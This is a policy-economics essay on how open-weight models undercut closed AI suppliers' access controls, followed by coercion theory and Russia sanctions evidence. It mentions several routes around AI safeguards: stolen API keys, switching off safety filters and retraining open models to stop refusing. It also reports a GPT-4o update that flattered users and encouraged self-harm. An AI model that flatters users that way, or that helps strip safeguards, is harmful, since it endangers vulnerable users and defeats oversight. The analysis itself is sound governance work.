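# How open-weight substitutes weaken access controls on AI models

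## Access levers and what can replace a restricted model

The AI model behind a chatbot or coding assistant is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models closed, meaning they don't release the weights, so customers can only send requests and receive answers. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

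A company that holds a model's weights can steer what people do with AI by choosing whom to admit, setting conditions, and removing users who break them. A government with authority over the company can steer use through it. These controls are called access-based levers. Their weakness is that a person who is denied access may be able to use another model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the public closed models on 3 December 2026. For a user who can accept a three-month delay, losing the newest closed model may be only an annoyance.

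### Routes to a model

The simplest way to access a model is through its developer. People use a website or an app, and programs send requests to the model through an API (application programming interface). Another company, called a host, can also run the model on its own machines and sell access to it. The developer of a closed model chooses the hosts and sets their terms, but any company that downloads the weights of an open-weight model and accepts the licence can host it without asking the developer.

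The remaining route is to download the weights and run them oneself. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting, on one's own hardware, from self-hosting more broadly, which includes renting cloud machines. The difference matters here because a cloud provider can close a customer's account.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became available through all of these routes. Kimi's launch announcement in July 2026 offered the model through Moonshot's apps and API and promised the weights by 27 July. The Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026) that on the day the weights came out, the hosts Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced support and Alibaba Cloud promised its own API for the model. It also reported that the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition had already put the model into their products.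 Once the weights were out, a customer refused by Moonshot could buy access to the same model from another company.

Open-weight models are often called "open source", usually incorrectly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the training data information that the formal definition of open source AI requires. The distinction hardly matters for access control, because users need a model's weights to run it but don't need its training data.

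### The levers and who holds them

A cutoff is the withdrawal of access from a user, a firm, a country or everyone. One example is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

API terms are a supplier's conditions for connecting to its service, such as identity checks, request limits and logging. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an agreement between OpenAI and the US Department of War was amended in March 2026 so that the department's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's commercial API.

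A use restriction is a rule in a contract, licence or policy that forbids certain uses. Suppliers often enforce such rules automatically. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*, the technical summary published with the weights, gives results for an 80-task coding benchmark that includes some computer security tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten of the 80 because of its "cyber guard".

The developer of a closed model controls its cutoffs, API terms and licence. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who runs the model can also spot unusual activity, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, but can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. With an open-weight model, whichever host the customer uses controls cutoffs and API terms, and the developer keeps only the licence. Kimi K3's licence, for example, attaches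 extra terms to companies that sell access to the model above a certain revenue or number of users. That clause binds large hosts, which have assets to lose in a lawsuit, but does little to restrict a private user who has downloaded the model.

A government rarely controls access to an AI model directly. Instead, it orders a developer or host to exclude someone, or sets conditions in a contract as a customer. Its control therefore extends only to companies under its authority.

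### Why nobody can recall released weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which fixed the problem for every user because they all relied on OpenAI's copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it and published a corrected version, but existing copies would have kept working as before.

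The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes removing a model from Hugging Face or GitHub as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined one can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also switch off safety filters that sit outside the model, and can retrain the model itself to stop refusing.

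A developer therefore has no further choice once it publishes the weights, and some developers wait a short time before doing so. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for about ten days before it published the weights, and to the upgraded Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve. During that time a developer can watch what early users do and still change its mind about publishing. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on such staged releases.

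### What it takes to run them

Copying weights costs almost nothing, but running the largest models is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes. It is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many blocks (896 here), of which only 16 process any one token, a small unit of text. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different blocks, so all of them must stay in the chips' fast memory.

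AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its data-centre chips, each with 288 gibibytes of memory, and checked the set-up on a standard set of school mathematics problems. AMD made no claim about speed. Eight chips are enough to load the model and get correct answers, but a business serving many users at a decent speed would want closer to the 64 or more that Moonshot recommends. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, priced a set-up of that size at about 17 million yuan, well over two million dollars, with a power draw of nearly 45 kilowatts. For comparison, Solaiman and colleagues put the chips for DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, at 256,000 dollars.

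Most people who ran DeepSeek on a home computer in 2025 were using distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of the large one, according to the technology outlet 爱范儿 in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). These had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, while the original had 671 billion. Moonshot published no such family of small versions with Kimi K3. The outlet estimates that holding K3's weights in memory would take at least 25 Mac minis, which would be too poorly connected to run it at a usable speed.

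Most users of a very large open-weight model will access it through a hosting provider. Hosted access to K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, which 快刀青衣 estimates is about a third of the price of comparable closed models.

### What an excluded user can do

Someone who loses access to a model, or dislikes its terms, has five possible responses. These differ mainly in who can still stop the user afterwards.

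| Response | Who can still stop the user | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Move to another closed supplier | The new supplier, and governments with authority over it | The new supplier's own terms |
| Use an open-weight model through a host | The host | Finding a host that accepts the customer |
| Run an open-weight model oneself | Nobody, on owned machines; the cloud company, on rented ones | Hardware and skill |
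| Get round the restriction and keep using the same model | The original supplier, if it notices | Detection |
| Go without | No one needs to | The loss of whatever the model was doing |

Users can respond to a restriction by substitution, which means switching to a different model, closed or open-weight, or by circumvention, which means continuing to use the restricted model through, say, a borrowed account or a stolen API key. Newspaper accounts of "evasion" tend to conflate the two, although they call for nearly opposite remedies.

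When users circumvent access controls, their requests still reach the supplier's own machines, so the supplier can check identities more strictly, look for accounts that behave like resellers, and block the ones it finds. These measures don't work against substitution, because users who have switched to another model have no account left to close. Stricter identity checks may even increase substitution by making the restricted model less convenient for customers who were never the target. The remedies for substitution are to offer terms good enough that users stay, persuade hosts and download sites to apply their own rules, or guard directly against the harm.

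Suppose a supplier tightens its checks and requests from a banned region fall by half. Some of the users who stopped sending requests will have given up and others will have moved to an open-weight model, but the supplier can't tell from its logs how many did each.

Two cases fall between circumvention and substitution. A customer may distil a closed model against the supplier's wishes, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Or somebody may steal the weights outright, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Both begin as circumvention and end with a substitute that the supplier cannot reach, so the supplier's defences can work only at the first stage.

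### What a lever is for

Whether substitution ruins a lever depends on what its holder wanted from it.

Access controls are sometimes meant to deny a capability, that is, to keep a particular person or state from being able to do a particular thing. Whether they succeed depends on the capability threshold, the lowest level of model ability that suffices for the purpose, and not on how far ahead closed models are. If the user can access any model that meets the threshold, denial has failed completely, and if that model is downloadable, the failure is permanent.

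The holder of a lever can also use it to extract a concession, such as a firm's consent to audits. The holder then needs only to make refusal worse for the firm than agreeing, not impossible. The strength of the threat depends on the firm's outside option, which is the best it can do after refusing the terms or losing access. A mediocre substitute weakens the threat without eliminating it, so the holder loses leverage gradually as substitutes improve.

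A supplier's ability to see how people use its model is more fragile than either of the other two levers. The supplier loses it when a user leaves, even if the new model is much worse than the old one. Cutting off a user also ends the monitoring of that person. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models without other measures moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Its evidence includes the spread of compressed models and users' turn to APIs in other countries. This kind of evidence shows that demand moved more clearly than it shows what people did afterward. A hosted substitute preserves some visibility, but for a different company, perhaps in a different country.

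The last purpose is to gain time before expected substitutes arrive. Three months may be plenty for a team fixing known flaws in widely used software but very little for a legislature. If an adequate substitute is already available, the restriction gains no time.

### Three users

A software firm whose programmers work with an AI coding model all day needs one about as good as its competitors have, and that level rises with every release. Open-weight models have become serious candidates by this standard. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, Moonshot's own figures give Kimi K3.1 Pro 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The firm doesn't need to buy chips, since 快刀青衣 estimates that a small or medium-sized company would pay a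 host between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of yuan a month. The firm is also easy to find because it signs contracts and pays invoices, and it wants to avoid being sued.

A sanctioned state body, such as a ministry or military unit that foreign suppliers may not serve, needs a far less capable model to translate and sort documents than to find unknown flaws in another country's networks. It can afford a room full of chips and has good reason to run the model on its own machines. The closest parallel is the US government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that it can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified, disconnected networks without negotiating a usage policy. The weights would serve a sanctioned body just as well if it could get the hardware. The chips need not be American. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Huawei announced that its Ascend chips could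 run the model, though this does not mean that a sanctioned body could get enough of them.

Some people want help with serious harm, such as fraud, hacking or making a pathogen. They usually have little money and may have little skill. The level of capability they need depends on the harm, so it stays fixed as open-weight models improve. For some harms, open-weight models passed that level some time ago. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For other harms, open-weight models may still fall short. OpenAI reported in 2025 that even versions of its gpt-oss models deliberately retrained for harm did not reach the company's "high" capability level.

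The rise in what open models can do is easiest to see in hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. It measured the effect with an in-house benchmark in which models try to exploit real software vulnerabilities. Constantin reported that the released model succeeded on 81% of the tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained with the material. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's count. Moonshot could therefore fairly say that its release added little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of models already available. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can build up over successive releases, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot had published in July, solved 33.3% of the tasks.

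## What economic theory says about the power to cut off supply

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the usual starting point for economists who ask what a supplier gains from being able to cut off supply. Hirschman studied Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours between the wars. He argued that trade can give one country power over another even when both enter it freely and both gain, contrary to the view that such trade is politically harmless. One side may gain much more than the other and so have much more to lose if the trade stops, which lets the other side make demands. How much a country stands to lose depends on how hard its supplier is to replace.

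Hirschman thought this kind of dependence could arise without anyone planning it. Germany tied its eastern European suppliers to itself by paying them more than the world price, but he denied that such subsidies were necessary. He thought ordinary trade between any big country and a small one could have the same effect. An AI company can create this dependence just by selling a good model, because customers arrange their work around it.

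Hirschman advised small countries to protect themselves by not doing too large a share of their trade with any one big partner. He also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. Economists now use a version of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, mostly to measure concentration among firms.

### The most a supplier can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turned Hirschman's argument into a model that they could fit to trade data. The model has a "hegemon", a country that can threaten to withhold supplies other countries need. They built the basic version around American financial services, but the logic applies to any supplier that has no legal authority over its customers and can only threaten to stop serving them.

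In the model's first stage, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, and can't change them later. In the second, the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer of continued access in exchange for money, a change in what the firm buys, or a political concession. In the third, firms produce with whatever inputs they still have.

A firm that accepts the offer gets its inside option, which is what it can earn with full access, less whatever it concedes. A firm that refuses gets its outside option. It concedes nothing but has to work without the hegemon's inputs. If V is the firm's value with access, T the cost of the demands and Vᵒ its value without access, the firm accepts only if

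V − T ≥ Vᵒ

The most the hegemon can demand is therefore V − Vᵒ, the loss the firm would suffer from exclusion.

Suppose a software company earns $10 million a year using a closed model and would earn $7 million using the best alternative if it were cut off. The supplier can impose terms that cost the company up to $3 million a year. If someone then releases an open-weight model that would let the company earn $9 million, the limit drops to $1 million, even though the closed model is as good as before. A better closed model would raise the limit again.

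The threat also has to be believable. In the model it is, because the hegemon deals with each firm separately and loses nothing by cutting off one small firm. Cutting off many customers at once can hurt the supplier too. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) measures one country's power over another by the damage it can do abroad for each unit of damage it does to its own industries. An AI company loses almost nothing by refusing one customer, but refusing a whole country means giving up its revenue from that country.

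*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) used bargaining theory to argue that unequal economic dependence does not by itself let the stronger side extract political concessions. The two sides bargain over how to divide the economic gains, and they will add a political concession to the deal only if trading it for money leaves both better off than bargaining over money alone. One implication is that a large state already getting the most it can from its trade cannot also gain political influence from it.

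The objection is compatible with the economic model, since money and political concessions both come out of the same gap. A supplier that charges each customer the full value of its AI model can't also get them to accept an audit unless it lowers its price. This exchange works best when the concession is a small burden on the customer and matters a great deal to the supplier. For example, most software firms would lose nothing by promising not to design weapons.

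### What a withdrawal costs the buyer

The size of the gap depends on what the buyer can use instead. Clayton and colleagues assume that buyers combine the products of several foreign suppliers into a bundle. The products are imperfect substitutes, so buyers like to have some of each. When one supplier withdraws, the cost of getting the same usefulness out of the bundle is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

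Here ω (omega) is the withdrawing supplier's share of the buyer's spending on the bundle, a number between 0 and 1. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers replace one supplier's product with another's. If one product becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers shift their relative purchases by about σ percent. The formula requires σ to be greater than 1. A result of 1 means the withdrawal leaves the buyer no worse off, and a result of 2 means the buyer needs twice the money to be as well off as before. This can happen even if no prices rise, because the buyer gets less from the products that remain.

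The formula follows from how this kind of model defines the price of a bundle, which is a sum of one term per supplier, raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). Each supplier's term, as a fraction of the sum, equals its share of spending. Removing a supplier with share ω leaves 1 − ω of the sum, so the price is multiplied by (1 − ω)^(1/(1 − σ)).

The table shows the formula's results for three shares. Clayton and colleagues used σ = 6 for goods and non-financial services and σ = 1.78 for finance. The middle row, σ = 3, is an illustration, not an estimate for AI.

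| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Supplier has 95% | Supplier has 85% | Supplier has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.78 | 47 | 11 | 2.4 |

The multiplier rises steeply as the share approaches 100%, and it would be infinite for a complete monopoly. It also rises as σ falls towards 1, where buyers need some of every product and even a small supplier could stop them. The two effects compound each other, and Clayton and colleagues use this to explain why the United States and its allies impose financial sanctions so often. Most countries spend little on finance, but the American-led coalition often controls more than 80 or 90% of the financial services they import, and the substitutes are poor.

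### Why a small rival takes away so much

With σ = 3, a supplier whose market share falls from 95% to 85% still looks dominant, but the extra cost it can impose (the part of the multiplier above 1) falls by more than half, from about 3.5 to about 1.6. A fall in share from 60% to 50% would reduce the extra cost only from about 0.6 to about 0.4.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, made the same point for a general audience. A target has almost no alternative to a supplier with 95% of the market and must accept its terms, but at 85% the target has real options. They concluded that American officials are wrong to think China's tiny share of world finance makes American power secure. Most of the damage to American leverage would come as the Chinese alternative grew from 1% to 10%. With σ = 3, that growth would cut the multiplier from 10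 to about 3.2.

The rival gains little of the power that the dominant supplier loses. If the supplier with a 15% share withdrew, the buyer's costs would rise by only about 8%. So a Chinese developer with a modest share of the AI market could do a lot to free customers from American suppliers without gaining much power over them, and it couldn't withdraw its weights once it had published them.

The effect of a cutoff also depends heavily on which suppliers withdraw together. If three closed suppliers each have 30% of spending and open-weight models have the remaining 10%, the multiplier is about 1.2 when one closed supplier cuts off a customer and about 3.2 when a government orders all three to do so. A single company's cutoff is weak mainly because the customer can switch to other closed models, so open-weight models matter most when the cutoff is coordinated.

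Buyers can also fall back on suppliers at home. Clayton and colleagues include this in their measure of power, which is the percentage of profits that firms would lose if the hegemon excluded them. For one sector it is

power = (β / (1 − β)) × s × (1 / (1 − η)) × log(1 − f + f(1 − ω)^((η − 1)/(σ − 1)))

β describes how quickly returns diminish as a firm grows, and they set it at 0.8. The sector's share of all spending is s, the part of that spending that goes abroad is f, and log is the natural logarithm. η is the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign products. They set it at half of σ, since a home product is usually a worse stand-in for a foreign one than another foreign one would be.

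In a hypothetical country that spends 1% of its input budget on AI models, buys 90% of them abroad and has σ = 3, a hegemon with 95% of the foreign supply could threaten firms with a loss of about 5% of their profits. The threatened loss falls to about 3.3% if the hegemon's share is 85%, and to about 1.2% if it is 50%. If the country bought half its AI at home, a hegemon with a 95% share could threaten a loss of about 2.4%. These losses are large for an input that makes up 1% of spending, but they cover only profits, and national income would fall by less.

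### Preparing for the threat

Governments in the model act before the hegemon makes its offers. They expect it to take the whole gap between their firms' inside and outside options, leaving those firms with only the value of the outside option whether they accept or refuse. So only the outside option is worth improving.

In the basic version of Clayton and colleagues' model, which concerns payment services, each government subsidises the home alternative and bans the hegemon's service. A payment system becomes more useful as more people use it, so every transaction that goes through the hegemon's system keeps the home system small and less useful. When one country leaves, the hegemon's system becomes less useful to the remaining countries, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the end nobody depends on the hegemon, so it has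 no power, and every country is worse off than if coercion had been impossible.

They describe total separation as an extreme result of a simple set-up, and their general model produces only a tendency in that direction. In that model, governments should do nothing if using a product more doesn't make it better and nobody's choices affect prices, because steering firms' purchases then can't improve their fallback. The prediction of separation therefore depends on scale effects.

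China and India are building their own payment systems, as Russia did before the sanctions of 2022. Clayton and colleagues doubt that these systems will replace the dollar-based one. But even an inferior system makes it easier for a country to refuse US demands, if it works well enough to limit the harm of being cut off.

A hegemon can do better by promising not to use all of its power. In the March 2026 model, it commits to taking no more than a fixed fraction of what a customer is worth with access. The software company in the earlier example, worth $10 million a year with the closed model and $7 million without, would then expect to keep, say, $9 million, so it has a reason to keep using the model. The supplier collects $1 million a year from a customer who would otherwise have prepared to leave. Clayton and colleagues prove that some such commitment makes both the hegemon and the other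 countries better off than no commitment. They interpret the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization as rules that help preserve American power by limiting it.

The promise has to be credible, which is hard when a government can override its own companies. The hegemon's product also has to beat the home alternative by enough to justify its price. The proof assumes this, so restraint looks less profitable as the alternative improves.

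### Copyable weights and scarce chips

Clayton and colleagues designed their home alternative with payment systems in mind. Each country has to build its own, and only its own firms can use it. By contrast, one developer's release of an open-weight model improves the outside option of every customer worldwide at once, without anyone having to subsidise a national champion. A downloaded model also works as well for one user as for a million, whereas a payment system is worthless with only one. Popular models attract more hosts and better tools, so scale still has some benefit. But countries that defend themselves by downloading the same model waste far less than countries that each build a payment system.

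Copying a model's weights doesn't provide the computing power needed to run them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that most nations and organisations can neither train nor host frontier models, so open weights give them an outside option only if someone else will run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open weights as a hedge against losing access to closed models and advises governments to keep lawfully obtained copies and the capacity to run them.

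The formula also depends on Clayton and colleagues' assumption that the target is too small for its switch to other suppliers to change their prices. This is reasonable for one excluded firm, since one more customer hardly affects a host. But chips are scarce, so if a large country lost access to every closed model on the same day, its firms would all look for hosted open-weight models at once, and hosts would probably run short of chips or raise prices. The power to cut off a country may therefore be greater than the sum of the power to cut off each of its firms separately.

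*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to research showing that talk of open models hides how concentrated the computing power and infrastructure behind them are. Someone who can't withhold a model may still be able to withhold the chips needed to run it. The strength of that power depends on market share and, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), on switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. Model weights are an unusually good inventory because using them doesn't use them up, though they do go out of date.

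### How long the buyer has

The formula describes a buyer who has had time to rearrange its purchases but not to build anything new. The loss is larger in the first days after a cutoff. Elliott and Jackson compare the short and long run using a 5% shock to the world's production of integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion. In the long run the loss is around $25 billion, because buyers adjust and pay more for circuits. In the short run, 5% of the roughly $5 trillion worth of products that contain circuits don't get made, so the loss is around $250 billion.

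They warn against modelling the short run by simply lowering σ. A lower σ represents costly adjustment, but factories that stand idle because they lack a cheap part are not adjusting at all. AI customers will probably vary a lot in how quickly they can switch. A firm whose software already sends requests to several models might only need to change a setting, while a hospital that must get a new model approved could be stuck for months.

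A supplier's power over a customer also depends on what the customer has learned. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its model, a company that adapts the model for an application, and a competitor that arrives later. As people use the application, the company gets better at adapting the developer's model, which makes it harder to leave. If what the company has learned works just as well on the competitor's model, the developer finds it harder to keep the company as a customer. A firm can therefore improve its outside option without building or buying anything by preferring methods and test sets that carry over to other models.

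### Which share to put into the formula

The formula is sensitive to how market share is measured, and measures for AI models differ. Suppose closed models process half of all tokens and cost five times as much per token as open-weight ones. They then account for 83% of spending. With σ = 3, the multiplier is 1.4 using the token share and 2.4 using the spending share.

Clayton and colleagues define ω by spending, which makes sense because what buyers are willing to pay reflects how much better they think a product is. Token counts would give a spam filter's output the same weight as a difficult piece of programming. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) takes users' willingness to keep paying several times the open-model price as a sign of substantial switching costs. It might equally mean that closed models are better at what those users do. Either switching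 costs or better performance would widen the gap between the inside and outside options.

Spending figures overstate closed models' share because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines buy hardware and electricity, and no model supplier records a sale. Prices per token can also mislead, because some models use more tokens than others for the same work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes Kimi K3 as priced in line with its frontier-level ability, and finds that it had no clear economic advantage over competing frontier models once speed and token use were counted.

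Neither share captures a fallback that nobody has used yet. A company that buys only closed models has ω = 1, so the formula gives it an infinite loss from a cutoff, even if it could sign up with a host for an open-weight model the next day. The formula works for a whole market, where somebody already uses the alternative, but it can greatly overstate the supplier's power when applied to a single customer.

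### Users who need a fixed level of ability

The smooth curve works well for a firm whose profit falls gradually as it gives up quality. It works poorly when a user needs a model to do one particular task, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a given piece of software, because then it only matters whether the model is capable enough to do it.

For such users, the formula gives only its two extreme values. If no available substitute reaches the threshold, the closed supplier has the whole useful market, ω is 1 and its power is unlimited. Once one substitute reaches the threshold, the models are interchangeable for this purpose, σ is in effect infinite and the multiplier is 1, even if the closed supplier still has 99% of ordinary sales. The supplier therefore loses its power over them on the day somebody publishes a good enough model, and its market share can't be used to predict that loss.

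In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) consider a country with two sectors. One can't produce without the hegemon's input, and the other also uses an alternative from a rival power. They ask whether the hegemon should pressure the firms or their government. Suppose a country's banks earn $10 billion a year by using American closed models and have no substitute. Its software firms earn $2 billion by using closed models and $6 billion by using a Chinese open-weight model, which the US government wants them to drop.

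Leaving scale effects aside, the software firms would refuse, because complying would cost them $6 billion and being cut off only $2 billion. At most they would give up a third of their use of the Chinese model. A cutoff of the whole country would cost $12 billion, so their government would order them to comply. That would leave Washington with $6 billion of unused leverage.

Pressing firms has an advantage over pressing governments when the alternative needs many users. Each firm that drops the alternative makes it less attractive to the others, and small firms don't take this effect into account. But downloaded weights keep working however many people abandon them. A hegemon should therefore lean more towards pressing governments when the alternative is an open-weight model than when it is a telephone network like Huawei's, the paper's example.

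### Threats that nobody carries out

In the basic economic model, no one is cut off. The hegemon knows each firm's outside option and demands the most the firm will accept, so the firm agrees. An actual cutoff therefore has a cause outside the model. The supplier may have overestimated its hold over the customer, the customer may have thought the supplier was bluffing, or the supplier may have wanted only to keep the customer from using the AI model, not to win a concession.

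Observed cutoffs understate a supplier's power because the customers with the worst alternatives give in and are never cut off. If a supplier threatens ten customers and only the two with good substitutes refuse, outsiders see two cutoffs, after which both customers switch to another model. These outsiders would conclude that the threat never works, when it worked eight times out of ten. Some missing cases point the other way, since a supplier that knows its threat would fail may not make it.

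Clayton and colleagues tried to detect threats that nobody has carried out by having language models read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, where executives discuss such threats. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Chinese firms, faced with American controls on semiconductors, reported spending more on research at home. In AI, researchers would need to look for successful threats in the terms that customers have agreed to, since customers who give in don't appear in the figures on who switched models.

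## What sanctions and encryption controls show

Economists have used customs records, company accounts and patents to work out what buyers did after government restrictions cut off a supplier. They have little data on threats that worked without restrictions being imposed. The largest recent case of imposed restrictions is Russia. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and their allies banned a long list of exports to it, while China, Turkey and many other countries kept trading. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) counts each product from each country as a separate variety and calculates that the bans covered close to 40% of the varieties Russia had been importing.

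### Detours and replacements

Like users who lose access to an AI model, Russian importers could get around the bans by buying the same product through a trader in a neutral country, or they could switch to a similar product from another maker.

*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian customs records, about 12 million of them for 2022 alone, to distinguish Western brands sold through neutral countries from substitute brands. The records include trademarks, so they identify Western brands even when the goods were made in China and reached Russia without passing through any country that imposed sanctions. Direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70%. For industrial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, sales of Western brands through neutral traders had made up for about a fifth of the loss by 2023. Switching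 to brands from neutral countries made up for another 23 to 40%. Roughly half of the lost trade was not replaced.

Egorov and colleagues reached a similar total by a different method, comparing imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned varieties before and after the invasion. Imports of the sanctioned varieties fell by 60% relative to the rest. Imports of sanctioned products from ten countries friendly to Russia rose by nearly 150%, but total imports of those products still fell by 31%, so about half of the loss remained. They found much less substitution, however, because almost all the growth in shipments from friendly countries consisted of goods made elsewhere, particularly in the countries that had banned them. The method probably explains part of the disagreement, since comparing with unsanctioned products removes any general rise in Russian purchases of Chinese goods, which the trademark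 figures may count as replacement.

One detour around the sanctions on Russia ran through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, found that such routes emerged within two to four months of the sanctions. They compared the exports to these countries that European countries recorded with the imports that the three countries recorded, and found that in both 2022 and 2023 more than $2 billion of goods left Europe and never arrived, most likely because they stayed in Russia.

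Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025) estimated in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, a later version of the same work, that this trade and ordinary re-export through the three countries offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact overall, but over 50% for many individual products. The low average does little to reassure a government that mainly wants to keep one particular component from reaching Russia.

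Enforcement reduced rerouting to some extent. The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, and the missing trade in those goods then fell somewhat relative to other goods. Chupilkin and colleagues found less rerouting of products whose sellers usually rely on bank finance, which suggests that banks were helping to enforce the sanctions. Neither the transit restrictions nor the banks' enforcement stops a Chinese manufacturer from selling its own product to a Russian customer.

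### What evasion cost Russia

Supporters of sanctions can accept all of this and still think the sanctions worked, because getting goods late, at a higher price or in a worse version still hurts the buyer. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) take roughly this view in *Working Around Sanctions*, arguing that, except for a few particularly sensitive products, export bans by only some countries can't reasonably aim to stop the target from importing.

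Emlinger and Lefebvre estimated that Russia's import prices rose by 13% on average after the invasion. Transport and insurance added about 3%, and sellers raised their own prices by about 9%. They attribute most of the increase to wider profit margins, since the suppliers that stayed had fewer competitors. Russia also moved towards cheaper sources. In 2021 it had paid 78% more for a product from a sanctioning country than for the same kind of product from elsewhere, so the switch probably meant accepting lower quality. According to *Decision to leave*, the prices of Western brands rose by about 25% more than those of neutral brands of the same product.

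*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) followed the 50 types of goods that sanctioning governments consider most important to Russian weapons production. China's share of Russia's imports of these goods rose from between 25 and 30% before the war to at least 75%. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid. Russia used to buy computer-controlled machine tools mostly from the countries that later imposed sanctions. It now has almost nowhere to buy them except China, and its markup on Chinese ones rose from modest to about 300%. The formula for supplier power implies that a rival supplier with a small market share gains little power over buyers, but here the sanctions removed most of the other suppliers.

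These markups are descriptive, and Russia was already paying China extra in 2021. Russia's average markup over world prices across all its suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war, partly because it bought some electronics from suppliers outside China at or below ordinary prices.

The loss also hurt Russian producers. Egorov and colleagues matched the customs records to the accounts of more than two million firms. Firms that had imported goods before they were banned lost 14% of their revenue compared with similar firms, and the loss was about as large in 2023 as in 2022. Among science and technology firms, the loss was about 20%. The affected firms also won fewer government contracts, so the state doesn't seem to have used contracts to compensate them.

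The evidence that sanctions worked is weaker for the goods that mattered most. Egorov and colleagues found that the bans did not reduce imports of the critical components used directly in weapons. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that countries that had not imposed sanctions fully replaced the lost volume for 37% of sanctioned products but for 73% of products on the weapons list, even though prices for goods on the list rose by 122%. Russia needed these goods for the war and paid the higher prices. However, Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the total value of Russia's imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period.

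This conflict arises partly because the 73% figure gives a minor bearing the same weight as a major category of computer chip. Another cause is probably that Risinger and Hilgenstock rely on exporting countries' reports, and they note that those countries have reason to hide sales to Russia. The safest conclusion seems to be that the sanctions damaged Russian industry broadly and made weapons parts much more expensive, but did not cut off their supply.

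### Preparing between two rounds of sanctions

Russia also had eight years to prepare for the sweeping financial sanctions of 2022. After it annexed Crimea in 2014 and faced a first, narrower round of sanctions, it developed its domestic payment system and connected it to systems based in China. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the 2022 sanctions had a rather muted effect. Another reason is that Russia redirected most of its oil shipments to new buyers and so kept earning revenue.

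If Clayton and colleagues are right, the 2014 sanctions weakened the 2022 sanctions. An AI company that cuts off customers over a small dispute could likewise weaken a later, more important cutoff.

### Chinese firms after American export controls

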